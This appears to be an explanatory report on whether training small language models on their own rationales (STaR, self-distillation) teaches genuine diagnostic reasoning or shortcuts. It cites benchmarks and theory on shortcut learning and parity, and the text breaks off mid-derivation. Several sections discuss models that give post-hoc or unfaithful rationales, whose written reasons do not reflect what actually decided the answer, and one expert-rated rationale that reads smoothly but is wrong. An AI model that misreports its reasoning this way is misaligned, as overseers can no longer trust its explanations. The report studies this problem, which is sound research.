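# Training small models on self-generated rationales: does it teach diagnostic reasoning or better-sounding shortcuts?

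## What are rationales, self-distillation and shortcuts?

Language models learn tasks from examples. Each example pairs a question with its answer, and may also include a rationale, a text that gives reasons for the answer. People or language models can write rationales. To train on self-generated rationales, a model first writes rationales and then learns from them.

Diagnosis is a natural test for the method because a doctor or a mechanic has to reason from scattered evidence to a conclusion, ruling out alternatives along the way. This reasoning is the diagnostic logic of the case. A model that has to write it out might learn to follow it, or might learn to write a plausible version while picking the answer in some simpler way.

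### Students and teachers

A language model generates text token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Developers first train the model on a huge body of general text. In supervised fine-tuning they train it further, on particular texts that they want it to reproduce. Given a question $x$ and a target text $y$ of $T$ tokens, they adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ (its internal numbers) to lower the loss

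$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to the $t$-th token of the target, after the question and all the earlier target tokens. The loss falls as the target becomes more probable. Suppose the target is a rationale plus an answer. A token in a false sentence then counts as much as a token in a true one, and since a rationale is usually much longer than an answer, most terms in the sum concern the wording of the reasons. A rationale that proceeds step by step and comes before the answer is a chain of thought.

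The target text often comes from another model. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) defines knowledge distillation as training a student model with guidance from a teacher model. In the classical form, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. After "the engine will not", for example, a teacher might give "start" 70% and "turn" 20%, and the student would learn both numbers. Sequence-level distillation needs less access to the teacher because the student learns only to reproduce the teacher's complete written responses, through ordinary supervised fine-tuning. A small model that trains on a larger model's rationales usually learns this way.

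Self-distillation removes the separate teacher. *UniSD* (2026) defines it as improvement through supervision that comes from the model's own behaviour rather than from a stronger external model. Developers can make a model's output worth learning from in two ways. They can keep only the better outputs, as STaR (2022), described in the next section, does with rationales. Or they can give one copy of the model extra information and have it teach a copy that lacks that information.

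Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, give the teacher extra information. The student sees a question, and the teacher is the same model shown the question with an expert's worked example. On a task that requires choosing the right software tool for a request, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 42% of the questions alone and all of them when shown the matching example. The perfect score is unsurprising because the example contained the solution. The researchers also read 50 of the teacher's reasoning texts and judged the reasoning valid in every one, which is more informative, although they were judging their own method. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) gives the teacher a reference solution instead. That teacher writes no rationale and only supplies probabilities for the text that the student has written, so self-distillation and training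 on self-generated rationales overlap but are not the same.

*Know Thyself, Teach Thyself* (2026) points out that a self-teacher and its student share their parameters and often their errors. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence that both are right than agreement between a student and an independently trained teacher.

### Who writes the rationale

A person, a stronger model or the student model itself can write the rationales in a training set. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of fine-tuning on chains of thought, describes how researchers obtain each kind. Human annotators may highlight the words in a text that led them to a label or write out their reasoning in full. Full explanations help models more, but in specialised fields only experts can write them, which makes them slow and expensive to collect.

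Prompting a large model for rationales costs far less than having people write them. These rationales often contain errors, so developers commonly discard any whose final answer doesn't match the known one. A student model trained on the rationales also picks up the large model's biases. When the student writes its own rationales, developers can apply the same filter and train it on those that reach the correct answer.

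It also matters whether the writer of a rationale already knew the answer. Someone who knows that a patient had pneumonia can work backwards and collect whatever evidence fits, and so can a model with the answer in its prompt. The resulting text may look just like reasoning that found the answer.

### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail when conditions change. One of its examples is a program that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. It worked well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The program had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scans. Some hospitals had many more pneumonia cases than others, so the program could guess fairly well from the hospital alone,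 having learned little about pneumonia.

An ordinary test could not have exposed this, because developers usually split their data at random into training and test sets, and the metal token then predicts pneumonia equally well in both. A program that relies on the token can therefore get a similar score to one that examines the lungs. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that developers can tell such programs apart only by testing them on data that differ systematically from the training data, as the scans from new hospitals did. They add that collecting more data does not solve the problem, because even large real-world datasets usually contain many such misleading regularities.

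They also describe a toy network that had to tell stars from moons. The stars and moons differed in shape, but they also appeared in different corners of the picture, and the network learned the corners. They observe that nothing in the training data could have shown it which rule its designers had in mind. Similarly, a network can match the label "pneumonia" to the token as well as to the lung. A rationale can point to the intended rule by mentioning a shadow on the lung and leaving out the token.

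### Maintenance rules turned upside down

Language models behave similarly on diagnostic tasks in text. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 6,690 multiple-choice questions built from 118 rules that engineers wrote for industrial equipment such as boilers, pumps and air-handling units. Each question describes a machine and the sensor conditions that triggered an alarm, and the model must choose the likely cause or the right maintenance action. For example, one rule triggers an alarm when a chiller is switched off but still draws more than 5 kilowatts for three hours. The expected answer is that an oil heater may be running.

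To test whether models read the conditions, the researchers swapped "greater than" and "less than" throughout and added the option "none of the above" to each question. The conditions no longer justified the alarm, so the researchers counted only the new option as correct. Mistral-Small chose the old answer in 48.75% of cases and "none of the above" in 16.63%, and in nearly all the rest it chose one of the other options. On questions that originally had four options, random guessing would pick "none of the above" 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored highest on the unmodified questions, chose the old answer even more often, in 63.43% of cases. When the researchers extended the test to eight models, none chose the correct option more than 24.0% of the time.

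Mistral-Small answers about 60% of the ordinary questions correctly, so reversing the conditions made it choose the old answer only about 11 points less often, though the extra option makes this a rough comparison. De Silva and colleagues conclude that models treat the rules as templates to recognise. Shared vocabulary explains little of this behaviour, because the four leading models lost only about two points on ordinary questions when the researchers masked words that appeared both in the conditions and in exactly one of the options.

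The percentages probably overstate the failure somewhat. The probe changes both the conditions and the list of options, so a general tendency to avoid "none of the above" would produce part of the same pattern. Some old answers may also remain reasonable after the inversion. For example, an oil heater can draw less than 5 kilowatts, and a faulty sensor can read too low as easily as too high. But the researchers checked the inverted questions by hand, and such cases seem unlikely to account for half of all responses.

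The researchers only prompted these models and did not train them on rationales. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, is also well above this report's limit of about 10 billion for a small model. The probe therefore shows the kind of failure that training on rationales would have to fix, but not whether it can. The researchers did fine-tune three 8-billion-parameter models on model-written rationales about air-handling units, and accuracy on questions about other equipment rose by 3 to 13 points. But those questions used ordinary rules, so the gain could come from closer attention to the conditions or from better recognition of templates.

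### Four things to measure

A benchmark score usually measures only whether the answer is correct. Measuring resistance to misleading cues requires a second test that varies the cue and the evidence separately. The answer should stay the same when only the cue changes, but it should change when the evidence changes and the cue remains, as in the inverted maintenance rules. If the model also writes a rationale, testers can check whether its statements about the case and the world are true. They can also check how faithful the rationale is, meaning how far it reflects what determined the answer.

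A model can have any one of these without the other three. For example, a model might read a garage's intake notes and name the fault. In its training notes, nearly all the cars with frost on them had a flat battery, and nearly all the others had run out of fuel. A new car will not start. According to its note, the engine turns over briskly, which rules out a flat battery, and the fuel gauge reads empty, so the correct answer is an empty tank. The table shows four ways the model might respond.

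| The only property present | Frost in the note? | Answer | What determined the answer | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | No | Empty tank | The absence of frost | "The driver reports a fuel leak." (The note mentions no leak.) |
| Resistance to the cue | Yes, but the answer is the same without it | Worn starter motor | The brisk turning of the engine, which the model misinterprets | "The engine makes a grinding noise." (The note mentions no noise.) |
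| True statements | Yes | Flat battery | The frost | "The car will not start. A flat battery stops a car from starting." |
| Faithfulness | Yes | Flat battery | The frost | "Frost on a car always means a flat battery." |

The model that correctly names the empty tank would change its answer to a flat battery if somebody added frost to the note. A reader who checked the rationale "a flat battery stops a car from starting" would find no error, but it gives no reason to prefer the battery to the tank. The claim that frost always means a flat battery is false, but it is the only one of the four rationales from which the garage could learn what is wrong with the model.

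We can stipulate what determined the answer in an invented case, but with a real model researchers have to infer it, usually by changing the input or the rationale and seeing what happens to the answer. Chen and colleagues use "unfaithful" in a narrower sense, for cases where the written reasoning ends in one conclusion and the model then gives another. All four rationales in the table would count as faithful in that sense, since none of them argues for a different answer from the one the model gives.

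Real rationales can mislead in the same way. De Silva and colleagues asked five experts to rate 27 rationales that Mistral-Large, a larger model in the same family as Mistral-Small, wrote for ordinary questions. The ratings were mostly favourable, but one rationale that scored 2 out of 10 concerned a pump whose motor ran at a constant output while the pressure stayed well away from its target. Mistral-Large interpreted the constant output as stable operation and blamed the pressure sensors. The expert replied that the motor should have been changing speed, so the constant output was itself the symptom. The rationale reads smoothly, and a reader who did not know pumps would have little reason to doubt it.

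Filtering by the final answer does not catch this kind of error. Chen and colleagues warn that many training methods wrongly assume that a correct result implies correct reasoning.

### Why small models

Small models are cheap to run. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, so it fits on a single graphics card, and a hospital or factory could keep it on its own premises. Small models are also often trained on reasoning they did not generate. The best-known case involves DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and is rewarded for the successful ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes six student models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, three of which count as small here, that DeepSeek fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples.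 According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek found that these students did better than smaller models it had trained directly by reinforcement learning.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers the explanation that small models rarely find good reasoning strategies on their own but can imitate those a larger model has found. It also takes the student models' success on some new types of problem as a sign that they have absorbed the reasoning rather than just copied its surface. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because success still means only getting correct answers, and the cues that worked on the old problems may also work on the new ones. Song and Zheng cite earlier work in which students closely imitated a teacher's style but were still less competent than the teacher.

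If small models seldom find good reasoning by themselves, then a small model that writes its own training rationales will produce few good ones to select from, unless someone gives it a hint or shows it the answer.

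## How is a model trained on rationales it wrote itself?

The method dates from 2022 and uses both selection and hints. *STaR* (short for "Self-Taught Reasoner"; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on rationales it had written itself. This required thousands of questions with known answers but very few rationales written by people; ten were enough for everyday multiple-choice questions.

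### STaR step by step

Each round has five steps:

1. The researchers show the model a few worked examples with rationales, followed by a new question, and the model writes a rationale and an answer.
2. They compare the answer with the correct one and keep the rationale if the two match.
3. For each question that the model got wrong, they mark the correct answer in the prompt and ask again. They keep the new rationale if it ends in the marked answer.
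4. They remove the marks and fine-tune the original GPT-J on all the rationales they have kept, each followed by its answer.
5. The newly trained model writes the rationales for the next round.

The rounds stop when accuracy levels off. Each round starts training again from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting, in which a model memorises its training texts instead of learning from them. Only the rationales that one round's model writes carry over to the next round.

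Without step 3, the model would never train on the questions it fails, and progress would end once it stopped solving new ones. Zelikman and colleagues call this step "rationalization". It produces answer-visible rationales, which are written after seeing the correct answer. In one worked example, the question is where shoppers put grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as correct. The rationale given is that the answer must be a place for groceries and that a cart makes the most sense. GPT-J imitates this pattern on the questions it failed. The researchers then remove the mark, so each resulting training example looks as if the model had found the answer unaided.

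### What STaR achieved

Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on CommonsenseQA, which has five-option multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and on GSM8K, which has grade-school math word problems.

| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, only worked examples with rationales in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without the answer-shown step | 68.8% | 10.1% |
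| STaR with the answer-shown step | 72.5% | 10.7% |

STaR brought GPT-J close to the 73.0% that GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger, scored on CommonsenseQA after training on answers alone. The answer-shown step added 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA but only 0.6 on GSM8K, or about eight questions out of 1,319. It supplied rationales for just 0.5% of the GSM8K training questions, so it could hardly have helped more there.

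The CommonsenseQA gain also depended on keeping the worked examples in the prompt during fine-tuning. When the researchers left them out, STaR scored 69.9% with the answer-shown step and 60.9% without it, barely above the 60.0% that GPT-J reached from answers alone. Without the worked examples, selecting the model's own successful rationales helped very little until the researchers added rationales written with the answer visible.

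The answer-shown step helped most visibly in long addition, where the rationale is a written sum with carried digits. After one round with it, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32%. Without it, the model did poorly on sums of one length until it had mastered sums one digit shorter. After 16 rounds, STaR reached 89.5% on sums of one to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on answers alone.

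Zelikman and colleagues also asked 20 crowdworkers to rank rationales for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's rationale above the untrained model's. But they were told to judge how well each rationale justified the answer, so the ranking mainly measures how convincing the text is. The workers also preferred the trained model's rationales to human ones from an existing dataset. The researchers don't take this as a sign of human-level reasoning, because many of the human rationales were careless and some were barely intelligible.

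GPT-J was a weak model by current standards. Qwen3-1.7B is less than a third of GPT-J's size, but it solved 51.5% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, before the further training that *Self-Distilled Reasoner* describes. A small model today can therefore write far more usable rationales than GPT-J could. STaR still needs a model that does better than chance at the start, and GPT-2, an older and smaller model, failed to start improving even on addition.

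### What the filter keeps

The filter in step 2 works well for addition because one wrong digit in the rationale nearly always makes the sum wrong. On a multiple-choice question, though, a model can reason badly and still pick the right option. For example, one CommonsenseQA question says a squirrel has run home and asks what a small dog is likely to be barking up. GPT-J correctly chose "tree", but its reason was that squirrels are not small dogs. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) used the same filter on rationales from a 175-billion-parameter teacher, and they also warn especially about multiple-choice questions.

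Filtering by answer can let many unsound rationales through. In an invented example, a garage's model reads notes on 1,000 cars that will not start and names the right fault in 600. Its rationale is sound for 450 of these. For the other 150 it is right for a bad reason, such as blaming a flat battery because the note mentions frost. The filter keeps all 600 rationales, so 25% of those kept are unsound. If the rationales for the 400 wrong answers were all unsound, filtering reduced the unsound share from 55% to 25%.

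Now suppose the garage shows the model the answer for the 400 failed cases, and every new rationale ends in the right fault. The training set grows to 1,000 rationales, 40% of them answer-visible. If half of those are unsound, the unsound share of the whole set rises to 35%. If only a tenth are, it falls to 19%. In STaR's final CommonsenseQA training set, about 10% of the rationales were answer-visible. That share was probably much higher in the first round, when GPT-J answered only about a third of the questions correctly.

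The filter also skews which bad reasons end up among the 150. It keeps the frost rationale for cars that had a flat battery and discards it for frosty cars with an empty tank. In the filtered data, the frost rationale is therefore always right, which makes frost look like a more reliable cue than it was in the garage. The answer-shown step partly corrects this by putting the frosty cars with empty tanks back into the training set. Whether the model learns the right lesson from them depends on the rationale it writes after seeing the answer.

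Lucky guesses add more bad rationales when there are fewer possible answers. Suppose the model solves the same 450 cases soundly and guesses in the other 550. With five possible faults, it would guess right 110 times, and about 20% of the kept rationales would be unsound. With two, it would guess right 275 times, and about 38% would be unsound. Zelikman and colleagues report that tasks where a lucky answer is likely, such as yes-or-no decisions, do yield many poor rationales, and they call filtering them an open problem.

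An alternative to the answer-shown step is to let the model try each question many times, with more randomness in its choice of words. Zelikman and colleagues found that this made the trained models worse, because it produced more correct answers with incorrect reasoning. The written sums also eventually became meaningless. Ho and colleagues, using a much larger teacher, found that repeated sampling helped. On one set of arithmetic word problems, a 6.7-billion-parameter student scored 33% after training on one rationale per question and 53% with up to 64. The most likely explanation is that a stronger model's additional correct answers more often come from sound reasoning, though the tasks and students also differed.

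### Where the rationale goes

Step 4 trains the model to write the rationale first and then the answer, but other arrangements are possible. The table gives the loss for each, where $x$ is the question, $r$ the rationale and $y$ the answer alone. Each logarithm is a sum over tokens, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

| Form | Loss | Does the model need to write a rationale at test time? |
|---|---|---|
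| Label-only | $-\log p(y \mid x)$ | No |
| Rationale-first | $-\log p(r \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x, r)$ | Yes, before the answer |
| Label-first | $-\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(r \mid x, y)$ | No, it can stop after the answer |
| Two-task | $-\log p(y \mid x_{\text{label}}) - \lambda \log p(r \mid x_{\text{rationale}})$ | No, the user can ask for the answer alone |

None of these losses depends on who wrote $r$. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024), for instance, compared the first three forms using rationales from a 7-billion-parameter teacher that had seen the answers, and students with about 2 billion parameters or fewer. For a question about friction, a rationale-first target explains that friction is higher on rougher surfaces and then gives option B, while a label-first target puts option B before the same explanation.

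The rationale-first loss equals $-\log p(r, y \mid x)$ by the chain rule of probability, and *Generative Reward Models* (2024) writes the loss for STaR this way. The label-first loss is the same quantity factored in the opposite order. The order matters because a language model writes from left to right. With the rationale first, the model learns to predict the answer from a rationale. With the label first, it learns to answer from the question alone, as in label-only training, and then to explain that answer. The explanation cannot have produced the answer, but learning to write explanations may still change how the model answers, because both tasks use the same parameters.

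A label-first model is therefore repeatedly trained in post-hoc rationalisation, giving reasons for a conclusion it reached in another way. This can also happen when the rationale comes first, since a model may settle on "grocery cart" from the wording of the question and then write a rationale that leads there.

The two-task form comes from Hsieh, Li and colleagues' *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023). They put a short prefix before each question to request either the label or the rationale, and the model learns to respond to each prefix separately. In the table, $x_{\text{label}}$ and $x_{\text{rationale}}$ are the question with each prefix. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much the rationale counts, and setting it to zero gives label-only training. The rationales came from PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that had not seen the correct answers. The student models had between 220 million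 and 11 billion parameters.

Hsieh and colleagues compared this two-task form with the rationale-first form on their smallest student, a 220-million-parameter model, using the same rationales. On ANLI, a test of whether one text follows from another, the two-task student scored 49.6%, the rationale-first student 43.5% and the label-only student 43.6%. On CommonsenseQA, the figures were 63.3%, 61.4% and 62.2%. Rationale-first training therefore slightly lowered the student's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, whereas it had raised GPT-J's by nearly nine points. But GPT-J was about 27 times larger and trained on its own rationales, so we can't tell which difference mattered. The smaller model may write such poor rationales at test time that its answers get worse.

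Chen and colleagues describe the trade-off similarly. Writing the rationale first lets a model break a hard problem into parts, but a small early mistake can lead to a wrong answer. They consider the label-first form especially suitable for small models, which make more reasoning mistakes and are often used where speed matters. In the two-task form, the model produces its answer and rationale in separate outputs, so they contradict each other more often.

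When GPT-J writes a rationale unaided, it draws the text from $p(r \mid x)$. In STaR's answer-shown step, it draws the text from $p(r \mid x, y)$, where useful rationales may be easier to find. The loss in step 4 then raises the probability of that text under $p(r \mid x)$. This trains the model to produce the same rationale when it isn't shown the answer, including any choice of evidence that made sense only because the answer was already given.

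### One signal per answer

STaR resembles reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Zelikman and colleagues write the expected total reward as $J$ and derive its gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters so that $J$ rises fastest:

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\hat r, \hat y \sim p(\cdot \mid x_i)} \left[ \mathbf{1}(\hat y = y_i) \, \nabla \log p(\hat r, \hat y \mid x_i) \right]$$

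Here $\hat r$ and $\hat y$ are the rationale and answer that the model writes for question $x_i$, and $\mathbf{1}(\hat y = y_i)$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. This factor filters out failed attempts, so they contribute nothing to the gradient. STaR only approximates this gradient because the model writes the most probable token at each step instead of sampling at random, and the researchers take several training steps on the same batch of rationales.

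Every token in a successful attempt receives the same credit, and the model learns nothing from a failed attempt, even one with four sound sentences and a single mistake. Developers could train a second model to judge each step, but *Self-Distilled Reasoner* points out that the labels needed to train it are very expensive.

### On-policy self-distillation

A newer method gives feedback on every token without a separate judge. It is "on-policy" because the student trains on text it has just written. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) explains that in ordinary distillation, the student trains on the teacher's text but has to continue its own text at test time, so it can reach states the teacher never would.

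*Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) divides each training step into two stages. The student first sees only the problem and writes a complete attempt. The researchers then run the attempt through both the student and the teacher, the copy that has also seen the reference solution. At each position, training moves the student's probabilities for the next token towards the teacher's. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* writes the loss for an attempt $a$ of $N$ tokens, with reference solution $s$, as

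$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} D\big( p_T(\cdot \mid x, s, a_{<n}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, a_{<n}) \big)$$

where $p_T$ is the teacher, $p_\theta$ the student and $a_{<n}$ the attempt up to that point. $D$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The main experiments use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_v p_T(v) \log \frac{p_T(v)}{p_\theta(v)}$, which adds up over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Training changes only the student.

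In the invented garage, suppose the student has written "The engine turns over briskly, so the battery is" and gives "flat" and "fine" a 50% chance each of being the next word. The teacher, which has been shown that the tank was empty, gives "fine" 90% and "flat" 10%. The divergence at this position is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$, and it would be zero if the two agreed. The method therefore corrects the student at the word where its reasoning could go wrong, and never checks whether its final answer names the right fault.

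But the teacher is given the solution, so it may assign high probability to words that the evidence does not support. Access to the answer affects the target for every token in this method, whereas in STaR it affects only the rationales for failed questions. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* reports gains in competition mathematics for students of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, but the method is less self-sufficient than its name suggests, because a stronger model had written the reference solutions.

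Much of the teacher's correction also concerns style. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* sorted tokens into mathematical ones and stylistic ones such as "wait", "maybe" and "therefore". For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average divergence was 0.85 on the stylistic tokens and 0.14 on the mathematical ones. Part of the gap arose because the teacher was running in a mode that encourages longer deliberation, but a large gap remained when both copies used the same mode. To keep style from dominating the training, the researchers cap how much any one vocabulary entry can add to the loss. Without the cap, the 1.7-billion-parameter student's accuracy fell during training. The divergences were measured on only ten problems, but they suggest that a student can pick up its teacher's style faster than its mathematics. The division between style and substance is rough, since a word like "therefore" can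 matter to an argument.

Researchers vary both the teacher and the training text. Song and Zheng note that the teacher may stay frozen, copy the student at intervals or follow it as a moving average. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* freezes the teacher at the model's initial state because this makes training more stable. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, move the teacher 1% of the way towards the student after each update, and find that training collapses if the teacher follows too closely. They also replace the student's attempt with the known correct response, and train the student to match the teacher's probabilities along that text. This saves the time spent generating attempts and avoids having the teacher continue a mistaken argument, where its probabilities may be mostly noise, but the student no longer gets feedback on its own mistakes.

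A student trained by the on-policy method still has to write out its reasoning at test time, as in the rationale-first form, and has no solution to guide it. The method also depends on the model being able to follow the solution. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* warns that if a problem is too hard for that, the teacher cannot give useful guidance even with the full solution in its prompt.

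## Why might learning to give reasons stop a model from taking shortcuts?

The case for training on rationales starts from how little a single answer tells a model. It has four premises:

1. Once a model has learned a cue that usually predicts the answer, little loss remains on the answers, so training pushes the model only weakly towards the evidence.
2. The cue does not predict most of what a rationale says about the case, so the loss on the rationale stays high until the model uses the evidence.
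3. A rationale divides a hard problem into steps that are each easy to learn.
4. The model then derives its answer from those steps.

If all four premises hold, a model trained on rationales should rely less on the cue. *Position* (Singh, Bastos and Mulang', 2026) similarly claims that a small model trained only on a larger model's answers has an incentive to learn shortcuts. The paper doesn't test this claim, and its theorems concern missing knowledge and limited capacity. The last premise is the hardest to defend, because a model can write steps that play no part in its choice of answer.

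### What a good cue leaves to learn

Suppose the invented garage sees flat batteries and empty tanks in equal numbers, and that the presence or absence of frost points to the right fault for 95% of cars. A model that knows nothing gives each fault a probability of 50%. Its loss per car is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats, a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. A model that uses only the frost does best by giving the fault it suggests a probability of 95%. Its average loss is then

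$$-0.95 \ln 0.95 - 0.05 \ln 0.05 \approx 0.049 + 0.150 = 0.199$$

The frost alone therefore removes 71% of the loss. It also reduces how much the model can learn from most of the cars, because each example changes the model in proportion to the error in its predicted probability. That error starts at 0.5 for every car. Once the model uses the frost, the error falls to 0.05 for 95 cars in 100, even though their notes also describe the engine and the fuel gauge. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes this effect, in which examples that a network already handles with one feature give it little signal for learning others.

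The remaining five cars still produce large errors. The model could remove the last 0.199 nats of loss by learning to read the gauge, but it could also just memorise the exceptions. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, demonstrated this with a linear classifier, which makes its decision from a weighted sum of its inputs. One input always determined the label, another agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 298 more were random noise. The researchers made the unreliable input ten times larger than the reliable one so that the classifier would learn it faster. After training on 1,000 examples, the classifier got all of them right, with a loss of about $10^{-9}$, by using the unreliable input for most examples and the noise to memorise the rest. Its accuracy fell below 40% on new data where the unreliable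 input agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

Puli and colleagues also prove that this kind of training makes a model rely more on the cue than on the perfect feature if the exceptions are few, the cue is large enough and there are enough noise inputs. But the labels in their example contained enough information to identify the right rule. They prove that a classifier with the same margin of confidence on every training example would use only the perfect feature, as long as the examples outnumber the inputs. Loss functions that encourage equal margins reduced shortcut learning in their tests on images and text. Shortcuts therefore come partly from how models are trained on labels, and rationales are not the only remedy.

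### What a rationale adds

Suppose each training rationale includes five findings from the note, such as whether the engine turns briskly, and each finding has two equally likely outcomes. A model that uses only the frost has a loss of $5 \times 0.693 \approx 3.47$ nats on these findings, about 17 times its remaining loss on the label. It can remove that loss by reading the note. The real figure would be somewhat lower, since findings that bear on the fault are partly predictable from the frost.

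The length of a rationale is a poor indicator of how much a model can learn from it. Most of the tokens are grammar and stock phrases, which the model can predict without reading the note. Copying a finding is also much easier than working out what it implies, so a model might learn to report that the gauge reads empty and still base its diagnosis on the frost.

The source of the rationale also matters. A rationale from a mechanic or a stronger model can contain facts the student hasn't learned, such as that a brisk engine rules out a flat battery. A rationale the student generates depends only on the question, the student's existing parameters, chance and, in STaR's answer-shown step, the correct answer. Selecting these rationales by their answers therefore adds no outside information beyond the labels. It can still help a great deal by training the student to apply knowledge it learned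 from general text. But a student that has never learned what a brisk engine implies can learn it only by generating the right guess and having the labels confirm it.

### Parity: a problem with no partial credit

The theoretical support for dividing a problem into steps comes mainly from parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The string 1, 0, 1, 1 has odd parity because it contains three ones. If the bits are random, someone who knows three of the four still has only a 50% chance of guessing the parity.

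Researchers usually study a harder version in which only some of the bits matter and the learner has to find which ones. If 32 of 64 bits matter, there are about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ possible subsets. A learner that has identified 31 of the 32 still predicts no better than chance, so the loss on the answer doesn't show that it is close.

A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, so about 61 labels could in principle be enough to identify the subset. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) notes that Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving systems of equations, can find it from a number of examples proportional to the number of input bits. But the subset is hard to find by gradient descent, which trains neural networks by gradually adjusting their parameters.

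Intermediate steps remove this difficulty. In the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the first pair has an odd number of 1s and the second has an even number, so the whole string has an odd number. Each step depends on only two earlier values. A string of 64 bits contains just 2,016 pairs, and the loss on a step falls as soon as the learner finds the right pair for it.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, were the first to prove that such steps can make an otherwise unlearnable problem learnable for a neural network. They analysed a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time while updating an internal state. The number of training updates it needs grows polynomially with the number of bits when it trains on the correct intermediate parities, but exponentially when it trains on answers alone.

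The positive result requires a correct label for every step, steps that each depend on only a few earlier results, and a sufficiently wide network. The negative result covers only full gradient descent, which uses the whole dataset for every update. Wies and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on small batches can learn parity without steps from a specially designed starting point. In their experiment, a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) with about 110 million parameters failed to learn 32-bit parity from answers alone in over 2 million updates, but learned it easily with the steps.

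Kim and Suzuki prove that a one-layer transformer can learn any such parity in a single large update if it trains on the correct steps. Their transformer has much of the solution built in, since a fixed component computes the parity of two bits and the network only has to learn which two earlier positions to combine. The proof also requires the number of examples to grow slightly faster than the square of the number of bits. Their proof that training on answers alone is not enough assumes that the gradients contain small worst-case errors. In experiments with 64 bits, 32 of which affected the answer, training on 100,000 answers alone made almost no progress, while training on the correct steps solved the problem.

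Later theory extends these results. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that a transformer with more layers can learn parity from supervised steps and carry out those steps internally. This is relevant to label-first and two-task training, in which the model answers without first writing a rationale. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proves that with training on the whole chain, the number of examples needed does not have to grow with the chain's length if the rule that generates each token is simple enough in a defined sense. But the general claim that functions which depend on many inputs at once require a chain of thought is still a conjecture, according to *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026).

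Ordinary rationales differ from the chains in this theory. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026), for example, counts an output as correct only if it reproduces every token of the given chain. But a diagnosis has many acceptable explanations, and a small model's own rationales may contain false steps.

The problems used by Wies and colleagues and by Kim and Suzuki also contain no misleading cue. Suppose we add a bit that agrees with the parity 95% of the time. A model trained on answers would probably learn this bit and stay at a loss of 0.199 nats, because partial progress on the parity does not lower the loss. A model trained on the steps has to learn the intermediate parities, which the extra bit alone does not predict. At the last step it can combine two results it has already written, which gives zero loss, or use the extra bit, which still gives 0.199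 nats. Combining two results is easy to learn, so training on the remaining loss has a good chance of removing the shortcut. This is the most favourable case for rationales, and it assumes that every step in the training text is correct and that the evidence comes before the conclusion.

### Deciding first and justifying afterwards

A model can also write good rationales without giving up the cue. If $x$ is the question, $r$ a rationale and $y$ an answer, the laws of probability require that

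$$p(r \mid x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, p(r \mid x, y)$$

This is true however the model works, but it also describes a procedure in which the model chooses an answer and then writes reasons that fit it. The garage's model could choose the fault based on the frost and still become very good at finding support for that fault in the note.

This procedure costs surprisingly little. Suppose every rationale makes clear which fault it supports, so that only one term in the sum matters. The loss on a rationale is then

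$$-\ln p(r \mid x) = -\ln p(y \mid x) - \ln p(r \mid x, y)$$

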